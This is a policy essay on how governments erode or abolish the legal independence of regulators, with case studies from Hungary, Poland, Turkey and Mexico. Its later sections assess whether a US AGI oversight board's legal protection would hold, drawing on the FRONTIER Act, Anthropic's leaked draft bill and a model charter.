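Budget per case is the easiest measure to misread. Dividing by completed cases would make the CFPB look very well funded, because it has opened only one new enforcement case and closed most of its examinations. Dividing by incoming cases is usually better, but it can also mislead. GAO reports that complaints to the CFPB about credit reporting have grown more than fortyfold, and Gradler says that many recent complaints are fraudulent or duplicates. Budget per complaint would therefore have fallen sharply even if the government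 had funded the agency generously. A fall in workload can instead hide a real budget cut by keeping budget per case steady. The number of firms an agency supervises is probably a steadier denominator.

The best way to avoid most of these problems is to compare the agency with similar ones over the same period. If the Grid Commission's real budget falls by 15% after an election while the average regulator's falls by 10%, general austerity probably accounts for most of the cut. The CFPB's loss of almost 40% of its staff should likewise be compared with departures from other federal agencies in the same 18 months.

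Where the law caps an agency's budget, as it does for the CFPB, the share of the cap that the agency's head requests is also worth recording. At the CFPB, this share fell from 93% in 2024 to 58% in 2026. The measure needs no adjustment for inflation and separates the director's choice from the limit that Congress set. A low share could reflect a thrifty director as well as a hostile one, so a reader should also check which work the agency stopped doing.

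## Takeover and abolition of regulators in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Mexico

A government that controls the legislature can change the law that protects a regulator instead of working around it. Political scientists call this de-delegation, which means passing a law to take back powers or protections that politicians had given an agency. In Europe a simple majority is usually enough, since few constitutions protect regulators.

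Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*, looked for every attempt by the governments of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain to take back powers from their electricity and telecom regulators between 2000 and 2020. They found attempts in all five countries. Ministers mostly wanted to hold down household electricity bills or to help large national companies, some of them partly state-owned. Right after Spain's telecom regulator heavily fined Telefónica, the former monopoly, the government capped the fines the regulator could impose. Germany's government took over a decision that had belonged to the regulator when it exempted Deutsche Telekom from having to open its network to rivals, in return for investment in broadband.

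Rangoni and Thatcher list 14 of these attempts that did not last. Governments reversed seven, designed four to be temporary and abandoned three at the proposal stage. Over the same period the regulators gained many new powers, and no government abolished one outright, though some merged regulators.

### EU law as an outside constraint

Rangoni and Thatcher give EU law much of the credit. Since the 2000s it has required member states to give these regulators fixed terms, protection from dismissal, separate budgets and certain powers. The European Commission checks national laws against these rules and can open an infringement procedure, which may end in the EU's Court of Justice. When Italy's government took over a decision about splitting up Telecom Italia, the Commission opened a procedure, and the government gave the decision back within weeks. In France the threat of a procedure helped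 stop a plan to put a government commissioner inside the telecom regulator.

The Commission can also act when the regulator does not object. A German law set out network tariffs in such detail that the energy regulator had almost nothing left to decide. The regulator stayed neutral, and German courts sided with the government, but the Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2021.

"Limited" still slightly understates the extent of de-delegation. Rangoni and Thatcher's chronology lists about 16 other cuts with no recorded reversal, 11 of them in Spain. Three of these made a regulator's budget depend on the state. Spain's energy regulator also waited about two decades to recover its power over network tariffs, which is a long time for an investor.

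EU law also does much more to protect a regulator's powers and terms than to control who gets the job. It therefore protects regulators less well against a government that wants its own people in every independent body than against one that wants cheaper electricity.

### Hungary's data protection commissioner

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to write a new constitution. András Jóri had begun a six-year term as data protection commissioner in September 2008. Parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds vote and only on narrow grounds, such as failing to declare his assets or being unable to work for more than 90 days.

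The government did not use any of these grounds. Instead, transitional rules attached to the new constitution ended Jóri's term on December 31, 2011. A new data protection authority opened the next day and took over his files. The prime minister proposed Attila Péterfalvi as its head, and the president appointed him for nine years.

The Commission sued Hungary. According to the Court of Justice's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary replied that a state may organize its data protection authority as it likes, and that independence means the freedom to do the job and doesn't give a particular person the right to stay in office. It also argued that if the fear of early removal compromises a regulator, the hope of reappointment must too. That is a fair point about reappointment, but it does not justify ending a term early.

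The Court ruled against Hungary in April 2014. It reasoned that if a government could cut a regulator's term short by restructuring the office, the threat could lead the regulator into "prior compliance" with politicians. Counting departures would not detect this compliance. Under the ruling, a state may restructure a regulator but must let the incumbent serve the full term, if necessary through transitional arrangements.

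The ruling did little to help Jóri, whose term would have ended five months later. Hungary had argued that it could undo the breach only by dismissing Péterfalvi early, which would repeat it. The Court answered that how a state complies is a separate question, and Péterfalvi stayed in office. HCLU's *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*, a statement on behalf of three Hungarian rights groups, says that one of them had warned the government that the Commission would sue.

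A formal index would have shown little damage. The new law declared the authority independent, banned instructions to it and lengthened its head's term from six years to nine. Gilardi's index would have lowered the score somewhat because the president and prime minister now chose the head instead of parliament. Hanretty and Koop's model ignores appointment, so it would have scored these changes as an improvement.

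### Why long terms can entrench a takeover

Laws passed in 2010 merged Hungary's telecom and broadcasting regulators into a single media authority. Members of the old broadcasting board had served four-year terms, and each party group in parliament had nominated someone. Under the new laws, the prime minister chose the authority's head and parliament elected a five-member Media Council by a two-thirds majority, all for nine-year terms. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán chose Annamária Szalai, a former Fidesz member of parliament, as head, and every member of the first council was a Fidesz nominee. In December 2011 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the media laws, mainly those covering the press, but left the council unchanged.

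Every index of independence scores long terms higher, because a regulator who will outlast the minister has less reason to please him. But long terms protect loyalists too. If a new government rewrote the Grid Commission's law, replaced everyone with loyalists and raised their terms from five years to nine, the Commission's score on Gilardi's index would rise from 0.71 to 0.74. If the government also banned reappointment, the score would rise to 0.80. The turnover rate (TOR) would also suggest independence, because a head who serves nine years has a rate of only 0.11.

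Long terms are safer when they expire at different times. If nine-year terms on a five-member board end at even intervals, a government that lasts four years fills about two seats (5 × 4/9 = 2.2). Hungary's parliament filled all five seats at once. Gilardi's 21 questions don't cover whether terms are staggered.

Governments can also extend their control by timing appointments. Szalai's successor, Mónika Karas, resigned in October 2021, almost a year before her term ended and six months before an election. The government could then give András Koltay a new nine-year term, lasting until late 2030, whoever won the election. Ennser-Jedenastik found that Western European governments are more likely to place allies in agencies with strong statutory independence, which suggests that governments outside Hungary have similar incentives.

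### Poland's rival council

The Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in Poland in October 2015, but not the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution, which protects the National Broadcasting Council. In June 2016 it passed an ordinary law that created a second body, the National Media Council, to appoint and dismiss the heads of public television, public radio and the state news agency. The lower house chose three of the five members, which gave the governing party control.

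In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament could not exclude the Broadcasting Council from these appointments, but the government left the new council in place. The government soon controlled the Broadcasting Council as well, because all its members' terms had ended in 2016 and the party and its ally, President Andrzej Duda, had filled the seats.

A rival body is very hard to detect with an index of legal independence, because the old regulator's statute can stay almost the same. Gilardi's question about whether an agency shares its powers might have revealed the change, but Hanretty and Koop's model omits that question and would have missed it.

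The telecom regulator's head, Marcin Cichy, was removed more directly, by a pandemic relief law of May 2020 that also changed the rules for his post and ended his five-year term more than a year early. The same party had appointed him in 2016, so a governing party may use this method on its own appointees too. The Commission opened an infringement procedure in July, but as in Jóri's case, EU law did not keep the regulator in his post, and Cichy's successor took office in September.

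### Turkey's decrees

In August 2011 Turkey's government issued Decree-Law 649, which let ministers supervise all activities of the regulators linked to their ministries. Rangoni and Thatcher credit the political scientist Işık Özel with introducing the term "de-delegation" in her study of Turkey. She attributed the backlash against regulators to nationalism, a very centralized state and distrust between politicians and bureaucrats.

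A general power of supervision may hardly affect a formal score, because Gilardi's index includes no question on supervision and the rules on terms and dismissal could stay the same.

When Turkey moved to an executive presidency in July 2018, new decrees let the president appoint the central bank's governor on his own and removed the governor's five-year term from the bank's law. The bank's score should have fallen on any legal index that covers terms and appointments. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, Murat Uysal in November 2020 and Naci Ağbal in March 2021. Ağbal had served less than five months and had sharply raised interest rates two days before his dismissal.

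In a ruling published in June 2024, Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the president's power to dismiss a central bank governor early, with effect a year later. By then Çetinkaya had been out of office for almost five years. Courts can restore legal protection for future governors, but a sitting governor has little reason to resist political pressure if a ruling takes this long.

### Abolition in Mexico

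Mexico's competition and telecom regulators had about as much legal protection as a regulator can have. A 2013 amendment wrote both into the constitution as autonomous bodies, each with seven commissioners serving staggered, nonrenewable nine-year terms. Candidates had to pass an exam before the president could nominate them.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in December 2018, thought Mexico's independent regulators were expensive and too friendly to private business. He cut their budgets and stopped filling vacant seats. By late 2021 the competition regulator had only four commissioners, too few for decisions that required five votes. In November 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the president had to nominate the missing commissioners. Until then, the regulator had kept a high score for legal independence even though it could no longer use some of its powers.

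In February 2024 López Obrador proposed abolishing the regulators. That June his party and its allies won the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution in the lower house, but fell three seats short in the Senate. They made up the difference when opposition senators switched sides. The amendment passed Congress in November and took effect in December, under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. It abolished seven bodies, including the competition and telecom regulators and two energy regulators. Mexico's courts could not realistically stop it, because a separate amendment adopted in October had barred them from reviewing constitutional changes.

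New bodies within the executive branch took over the work in 2025, so the formal score must have dropped steeply. Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada was only a weak outside constraint, because it requires the telecom regulator to be independent of phone companies but not of ministers.

### Which techniques an index would catch

| Technique | Example | Legal step | Likely effect on a formal index |
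|---|---|---|---|
| End a term by reorganization | Hungary's data protection commissioner, 2011 | Clause attached to a new constitution | Little change, or a rise |
| Give loyalists long terms | Hungary's media authority, 2010 | New laws, with a two-thirds vote to elect the council | Rise on term length |
| Create a rival body | Poland's National Media Council, 2016 | Ordinary law | Almost none |
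| Let ministers supervise | Turkey's regulators, 2011 | Decree | Small fall, or none |
| Remove the fixed term | Turkey's central bank, 2018 | Decree | Clear fall |
| Abolish the regulator | Mexico, 2024 | Constitutional amendment | Steep fall |

An index is best at detecting the crudest methods, which newspapers report anyway. Hungary and Poland kept statutes that looked respectable, perhaps partly because both had to answer to the European Commission. If so, EU law may have prevented some takeovers but also pushed governments towards methods that are harder to measure.

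These cases also complicate the finding that veto players and the rule of law are associated with more independence in practice. Constitutional protection adds veto players, but it fails when a party or coalition wins enough seats that it no longer needs their agreement, as Fidesz did in 2010 and Mexico's governing coalition did in 2024.

### Removing the appointees in Poland

When a new government replaces the party that took over the regulatory agencies, it inherits appointees it has good reason to distrust but whose terms it has promised to respect. It can wait for those terms to end, which leaves the losing party in control of the agencies for years, or remove the appointees early, which is what it criticized its predecessor for doing.

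Donald Tusk's coalition took power in Poland in December 2023 without enough votes to override President Duda's vetoes, so it bypassed the National Media Council. The culture minister, acting for the state as owner of the public broadcasters, used company law to dismiss their managers. After Duda vetoed money for the broadcasters, the minister put them into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them.

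Judges who keep the company register disagreed about whether these steps were valid. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the liquidation in January 2024, but the government ignored the ruling, arguing that Law and Justice had packed the Tribunal. That argument has some merit, but governments of both camps had now changed who ran public television in defiance of a Tribunal ruling.

The Broadcasting Council stayed in place and held back licence-fee money from the public broadcasters. In July 2025 the lower house voted to bring its chair, Maciej Świrski, before the State Tribunal, a special court for senior officials. This route is slow and requires specific charges, but it does not bypass the body that the law puts in charge, as the use of company law did.

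### Hungary after the election of 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority, so it could change the law openly. In June parliament amended the media law by 145 votes to 39, according to Teraz.sk's *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií* (2026). HVG's *Szombaton megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása* (2026) reports that the amendment ended the terms of the heads of public media the day after it appeared in the official gazette.

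Koltay lost his post as chair of the Media Council at the same time. On July 1 Magyar announced that Koltay was also leaving as head of the media authority, as Magyar had proposed. Népszava's *Felmentik az NMHH elnökét* (2026) quotes Magyar's only comment, that the country was on the way to independent public media. The authority also regulates telecoms, and EU telecom law allows the dismissal of a regulator's head only if he no longer meets conditions that national law set before his appointment. Magyar's comment does not clearly identify any such condition that Koltay had ceased to meet.

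Two other posts raise the same issue.

- **The head of the competition authority.** Csaba Rigó received a new six-year term in March 2026, a month before the election. In December Tisza's members of parliament introduced a bill to end it on January 1, 2027, according to MTI's *Magyar Péter* (2026). Czinkóczi (2026), in *Leváltaná a Tisza a Gazdasági Versenyhivatal elnökét*, describes the bill as a fundamental review of the authority's organization and management.
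- **The president of Hungary.** Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected until 2029, refused to resign. In July parliament ended his term by constitutional amendment. Sulyok signed it, saying that it violated constitutional principles but that parliament had followed a lawful procedure, Xinhua's *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026) reports.

The competition bill ends a term through a reorganization, which closely resembles what the Court of Justice condemned in Jóri's case. That case concerned data protection, but the Court applied similar reasoning to telecoms in 2016, after Spain merged its regulators and cut short the terms of two members of the telecom board. EU law also protects decision-makers at competition authorities from arbitrary dismissal. Magyar's party could avoid the problem by reforming the authority and letting Rigó finish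 his term, or by showing that he had broken a rule that applied when he took the job.

Magyar's government has backed down over EU law at least once. Domány (2026), in *A HVG cikke után a Tisza visszalép az önálló hatóságok rendeletalkotási jogának*, reports that Tisza dropped a plan to take away independent regulators' power to write rules after the weekly HVG warned that the plan could lead to an infringement procedure. This fits Rangoni and Thatcher's finding that the threat of a case can be enough to make a government back down.

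The same kind of argument did not save SZTFH, an agency created in 2021 whose work includes gambling and tobacco concessions. In September it argued that EU law required a body independent of the central government for some of its tasks (Népszava, *Megszólalt az SZTFH*, 2026). The government had decided to wind it up by the time its head resigned in October (Czinkóczi, *Lemondott a koncessziós hatóság elnöke*, 2026), so a requirement to have an independent regulator does not necessarily protect the existing one.

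### Who fills the seats afterwards

Removing appointees is easier to defend if the replacements are not simply the winner's own people. Hungary's new media law partly guards against this on paper. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, praises its boards with balanced membership and its open competitions for senior jobs, but warns that some of its rules could still let people undermine editorial independence. Portfolio's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) makes a similar criticism and notes that the bill went through quickly as a proposal from individual members of parliament.

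In September, in the first elections under the new system, parliament elected Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer, to chair the Media Council by 132 votes to 52, according to MTI's *OGY* (2026). It also elected three Tisza nominees and one from the far-right opposition party Mi Hazánk. The Tisza nominees received 186 or 187 votes with none against, so Fidesz members must have supported them. Parliament then rejected the nominees of Fidesz and its ally KDNP, though a committee had backed them the day before. The speaker said parliament must vote again on rejected nominees who have the support of a third of its members.

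Earlier that month, parliament also left opposition nominees off a new board for public media. Népszava's *Megválasztották a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait* (2026) reports that a Tisza politician said the party could not accept anyone who had actively taken part in the propaganda of the past 16 years. The concern is understandable, but seats for the opposition are a much weaker check if the majority decides which opponents are acceptable.

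The strongest argument for removing the old appointees is that winning one election should not let a party control regulators for a decade or more. The strongest objection is that every later majority can also remove the appointees it inherits. Polyák knows that parliament ended Koltay's term with an amendment and could end his the same way, so the Court's worry about prior compliance applies to him too.

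The new terms are shorter, which reduces that risk somewhat. The table is based on the assumption that Hungary will hold its next election on schedule in spring 2030.

| Post | Term | Time a newly elected government would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the media authority (Koltay) | December 2021 to December 2030 | More than 4½ years after the 2026 election |
| Head of the competition authority (Rigó) | March 2026 to March 2032 | Almost 6 years after the 2026 election |
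| Media Council chair (Polyák) | September 2026 to September 2031 | About 1½ years after the 2030 election |
| Media Council members | September 2026 to September 2030 | About 5 months after the 2030 election |

A government that can fill a seat within months has much less reason to break the law to get it. But it can also choose almost the whole council soon after taking office, so the council's independence will depend heavily on whether parliament accepts nominees from the other side. Cutting the terms from nine years to five for the chair and four for the members lowers the score on Gilardi's index. On term length, Orbán's 2010 law would therefore score as a gain in independence, and its partial reversal in 2026 as a loss.

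## Whether an AGI board's legal protection would hold

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the US bill that comes closest to creating an AI regulator, would give that regulator no protection from politicians. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for AI developers' safety plans and license the private organizations that check the largest developers. The line in the definitions that creates the post provides only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the holder. The bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. Gilardi gave a score of zero where a ministry regulated the sector itself, so he would have to give this arrangement zero too.

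*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The bill also gives the office no budget and no special power to hire experts. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* covered an earlier draft in June. That draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing center, into law, with $100 million a year for three years. The Commerce Secretary would still have chosen its director.

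### Who could stop a dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which means roughly a risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

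These rules protect companies from a Secretary who blocks too much, but they don't protect the public if he fails to block something dangerous. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary, who doesn't have to act on it. The bill requires evaluators to be independent only of the AI industry.

A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress has the same weakness in a different form. The draft leaked in October 2026, and its threshold for blocking a model is similar, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Federal judges serve for life,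 so few regulators have as much protection as they do. But the judges could not act until the department filed a petition, and a president who wanted the model released could tell it not to file. Evaluators could also certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it.

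The Trump administration has considered a third design, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the proposed regulator as independent, but it would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to 第一财经's *美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型* (2026). Its position would be much like that of the audit regulator whose board the SEC replaced, and the President can now probably dismiss the SEC's members as well. The administration drafted an executive order to create the body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the plan stalled. An executive order would protect the body even less than a statute, because a president can revoke it without Congress.

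Other bills rely on the executive branch or on an agency that the President now controls. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce a Senate measure (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test advanced models, and in September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

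The EU's AI Act requires more. Under Article 70, the national authorities that enforce it must act "independently, impartially and without bias" and have enough money, staff and expertise. Unlike EU telecom law, the Act sets no minimum term and no limits on dismissal. But the data protection directive that Hungary broke in 2011 had no such rules either, only a requirement of "complete independence", and the Court of Justice still ruled that Hungary could not end András Jóri's term early. The Court might read the AI Act in a similar way, though the Act's wording is a little weaker. However, the European Commission, not the national authorities, supervises the most capable general-purpose models, through an AI Office that is part of its own staff.

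In the United States, a board overseeing a government-run AGI project would need a separate law. The FRONTIER Act would hardly affect such a project because the act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The closest existing American body is probably the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites. It can only make recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy may reject.

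### A model charter

A much stronger law is not hard to write. The table shows a charter for a five-member AGI board and its score on Gilardi's index.

| Group | What the charter provides, with Gilardi's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Six-year term (0.80); government and parliament share the appointment (0.75); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government post (1); no reappointment (1); must be independent (1) | 0.870 |
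| Board | The same rules for the other four members, with staggered terms | 0.870 |
| Government and parliament | Law declares the board independent (1); annual report to government for information (0.67); the same to parliament (0.67); only courts can overturn decisions (1) | 0.835 |
| Finance and organization | Compulsory fees from AI companies (1); an audit office checks the budget (0.67); board decides its own structure (1) and staffing (1) | 0.918 |
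| Powers | Board alone decides whether a covered model may be trained or released (1) | 1 |

The board's total score is 0.90, above the maximum of 0.83 among the 106 Western European regulators that Gilardi scored. If the board had to share its powers with the government, its score would fall to 0.75. Shared powers are more realistic, because few defense ministries would give up all control over a technology with military uses.

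The index does not cover some of the provisions that matter most. Staggered terms add nothing to the score, and they protect this board less than one might expect. With six-year terms, one of the five seats opens about every 14 months, so a government that lasts four years fills three or four of them. Ten-year terms would limit it to about two. The government in office when the board starts work fills all five seats, even if some of the first terms are short. Since governments tend to put allies in protected posts, the charter should let the opposition choose some of the first members.

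Fee funding is also open to dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by three current or former AI policy experts, compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They want only neutral money to fund the work of defining "safe", but would let companies pay for shared testing tools. The comparison fits Anthropic's draft better than the charter, because a company could shop around among the draft's self-certified evaluators, as banks did among rating agencies, but could not take the charter's compulsory fee to a more lenient board. Companies could still influence the board by offering its members jobs later, which the charter doesn't prohibit.

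### What the Western European data would predict

Hanretty and Koop's regression gives a rough idea of how much such a charter might help. This is an illustration only, because their data come from 87 Western European regulators that oversee things like phone networks and medicines. On their scale, the average regulator scores 0.45 for formal independence and the best-protected one 0.99. Moving from the average to the top would change actual independence by

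1.12 × (0.99 − 0.45) ≈ 0.6 units

or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient implies a gain of anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.96. It is also slightly generous to put the charter at the top, because Hanretty and Koop's highest category for term length is more than six years.

If the rule of law were one standard deviation weaker, about the difference between the United Kingdom and Spain, predicted independence would fall by 0.56 units, nearly the whole gain. A country could therefore adopt the strongest statute in the sample and end up with a board about as independent as an average regulator in a country with a stronger rule of law. Individual agencies also vary a lot. If their independence varies as much around the prediction as it does around the sample average, almost a quarter of agencies with the strongest statute would still be less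 independent than the average agency.

Hanretty and Koop's departure-based measure would also understate the board's success. If no head can serve more than six years, the board's turnover rate (TOR) is at least 0.17. Even if every head finished her term and none left soon after a change of government, the board would score only 1.42, below the 1.6 that the regression predicts.

### What is different about AGI

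The 87 regulators had years to build a reputation, and Gifford Pinchot's forestry bureau had a broad coalition behind it by the time it took on the Speaker of the House. An AGI board might not have that much time. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI could fully take over the work of improving itself as early as 2027. If he is roughly right, the board could face its hardest decision under its first members, before outsiders have reason to trust its judgment.

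CAISI's recent history is discouraging because it shows how much a government may care about who tests AI models. Collin Burns left as its head in April 2026 after less than a week. According to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. CAISI has no legal independence, so these departures don't show that a statute would fail.

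The stakes would also be much higher. A government has a reason to override a regulator when

gain from overriding > expected legal cost + expected political cost

Slovenia's government overrode its energy regulator to cut electricity charges by an estimated €19.5 million. A government that believes it is racing a rival country to AGI may see a gain thousands of times larger in overriding an AGI board, but the consequences for the minister responsible do not grow in proportion. In either case, a judge can order him to obey the law and voters can remove him. A disaster would make the political consequences much worse, but it might never happen, and a minister who expects his country to reach AGI first may persuade himself that it won't.

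Governments have other tools for controlling AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the order by the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Creating a board would not remove such powers unless its statute did so explicitly. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still cite another reason for a restriction, such as trade policy.

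Secrecy makes interference harder to detect. The Council on Foreign Relations experts note that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, while tests of advanced AI soon would. If a board's decision to halt a model is secret, a minister can overrule it without anyone outside the government knowing. A journalist could still learn that a board member had resigned, but the member might go to prison for explaining why.

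The board would also depend on the executive for things that an electricity regulator rarely needs.

- **Security clearances.** Members who lose their clearance cannot read the reports they are supposed to judge. American courts have generally refused to review the reasons for such decisions since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A president could therefore sideline a member without dismissing her.
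- **Computing power.** Testing a large model takes a lot of specialized hardware. In a state project, the people under review would probably control it.
- **Access to models.** Today companies decide whether outside evaluators may test a model and on what terms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations experts. A statute could require access, but the board would still need someone to enforce that requirement against a military laboratory.

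The charter could reduce this dependence by giving the board its own computers, guaranteed access and a right to challenge the loss of a clearance in court, though none of these would raise the board's score.

### Void removal protection in the United States

In the United States, the charter's removal clause would almost certainly be void after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve's exception would be little help, because it rests on the history of national banks. A president would then be able to replace the whole board in a day. Yet if a coder gave zero for both dismissal and the fixed term, the charter's score would fall only from 0.90 to 0.80, still close to the highest that Gilardi found anywhere.

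Congress can still decide what happens if the board does nothing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which CAISI must test each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If companies submitted 20 models a year and a hiring freeze left CAISI able to test only 15, developers could release the other five untested and without government approval.

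If the law instead prohibited release until the board approved, the same freeze would leave five models waiting, and their developers would have a strong reason to lobby for more testers. Firing members or leaving their seats empty would also stop releases instead of allowing them. This rule is probably the best substitute for removal protection, but a president could still appoint people who approve everything, and companies tired of waiting might press Congress to abolish the board.

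States could offer another check. *Slaughter* concerns the President's power over federal officials, so a state could still protect the members of its own AI board from its governor. But the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's draft is written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on those grounds. If Congress passes either one, it will remove the state check and leave the federal decision to a member of the President's cabinet.

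### Why the protection might hold anyway

Public attention could deter attacks on the board. In September 2026 a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding AI safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Carpenter thinks such varied support protects an agency, though a board would have to earn it for itself. But an AGI board would always attract attention, which can also tempt legislators to intervene.

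Companies may also prefer a predictable regulator to a powerful minister. 第一财经 reports that the administration began considering the FINRA-style body after technology leaders complained that its recent attempts to slow the release of advanced models were too arbitrary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for such a body in July 2026. Under it, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

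The number of veto players in Washington is about to rise. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and plan bills on independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), while a Republican remains president. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how to proceed. Divided government would make a board's statute hard to repeal, but the President's veto also makes one hard to pass. Divided government also does little to stop a president from acting alone to dismiss members, revoke clearances or decline to spend money.

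Commitments to other countries could help more, because a president who changed them alone would face consequences. EU law has protected energy and telecom regulators against many of their own governments' attempts to take back powers. A treaty could let allies inspect an American AGI project, or make their cooperation on chips and security depend on the board's independence. No such treaty exists, and the countries most able to demand one rely on the United States for defense.

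There is also an objection to insulating the board at all. Decisions about AGI could affect everyone's safety, income and political power, so the people who make them should answer to voters. Voters could not easily remove the members of a protected board. The same protection would make the board's mistakes harder to correct, including any it made because it was too close to the companies it oversees.

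### Whether anyone would punish interference

Central banks have an unusual advantage over other regulators. Investors who fear that a loyalist governor will allow more inflation can demand higher interest on the government's debt within hours, so the government pays for its interference while it is still in office. An AGI board would need a similar group that can see interference, loses from it and can penalize the government for it.

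Investors in AI companies would be a poor substitute. If a government overruled the board and let a company release a dangerous model, the company's shares would probably rise, as EDP's did in 2006 after Portugal's government overruled the energy regulator. AI companies would defend the board's independence mainly when its decisions favored them. They would object loudly if a minister blocked a model that the board had approved, but they would have much less reason to object if the minister let them release one that the board wanted to stop.

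Rivals are a partial exception, because a company that has waited for the board's approval will be angry if a competitor proceeds without it. This anger could protect the board against favors for a single company, but not against a general decision to let every company go faster.

Liability could make insurers and lenders take the board's warnings seriously even if the government did not. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop of the framework it examines. If a developer had to pay for the harm its model caused, and a court could consider that it had ignored the board's warning, its insurers and lenders could charge more or refuse to cover the release. This would work best for harms the company could afford to pay for, because once damages exceed what it owns, a larger catastrophe costs its investors nothing extra.

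A state AGI project would have no shareholders and probably no insurers. Those watching it would mostly be legislators with clearances, its own staff and allied governments. The Council on Foreign Relations experts expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be wary of accepting an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Washington would place some value on the allies' trust, and they could withdraw it over interference. But they could do so only if they learned of the interference, and they would take months or years to react rather than hours.

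The charter would probably protect the board against routine pressure in a country where ministers usually obey the law. It is much less likely to do so when a government badly wants to finish a system that the board wants to stop, which is the situation the board exists to handle.

### Warning signs in the first year

Departures reveal little about a new board in its first year. A head who faced the average Western European risk of leaving would have an 83% chance of still being in office after a year. At the very high turnover rate of Brazil's central bank governors in the 1992 study, the chance would still be 51%. Political vulnerability (VUL) can't be calculated until the government changes. Observers would therefore need signs that appear sooner.

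| Sign | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow start | Days from the law taking effect until the board can vote | Careful vetting of candidates |
| One-sided appointments | Members' past work for the governing party or for AI companies | Few other people have the expertise |
| Clearance problems | Members and staff who have lost a clearance or waited more than six months for one | A general backlog |
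| Lack of access | Share of the models and computing time the board requested that it received | A shortage of hardware |
| Untested releases | Share of covered models released before the board had finished testing | A sudden rise in submissions |
| Orders from elsewhere | Ministers' orders on models that the board is responsible for | A real emergency outside the board's powers |
| Overruled decisions | Number of times the government reversed the board, including in secret | A mistake that the board itself admits |

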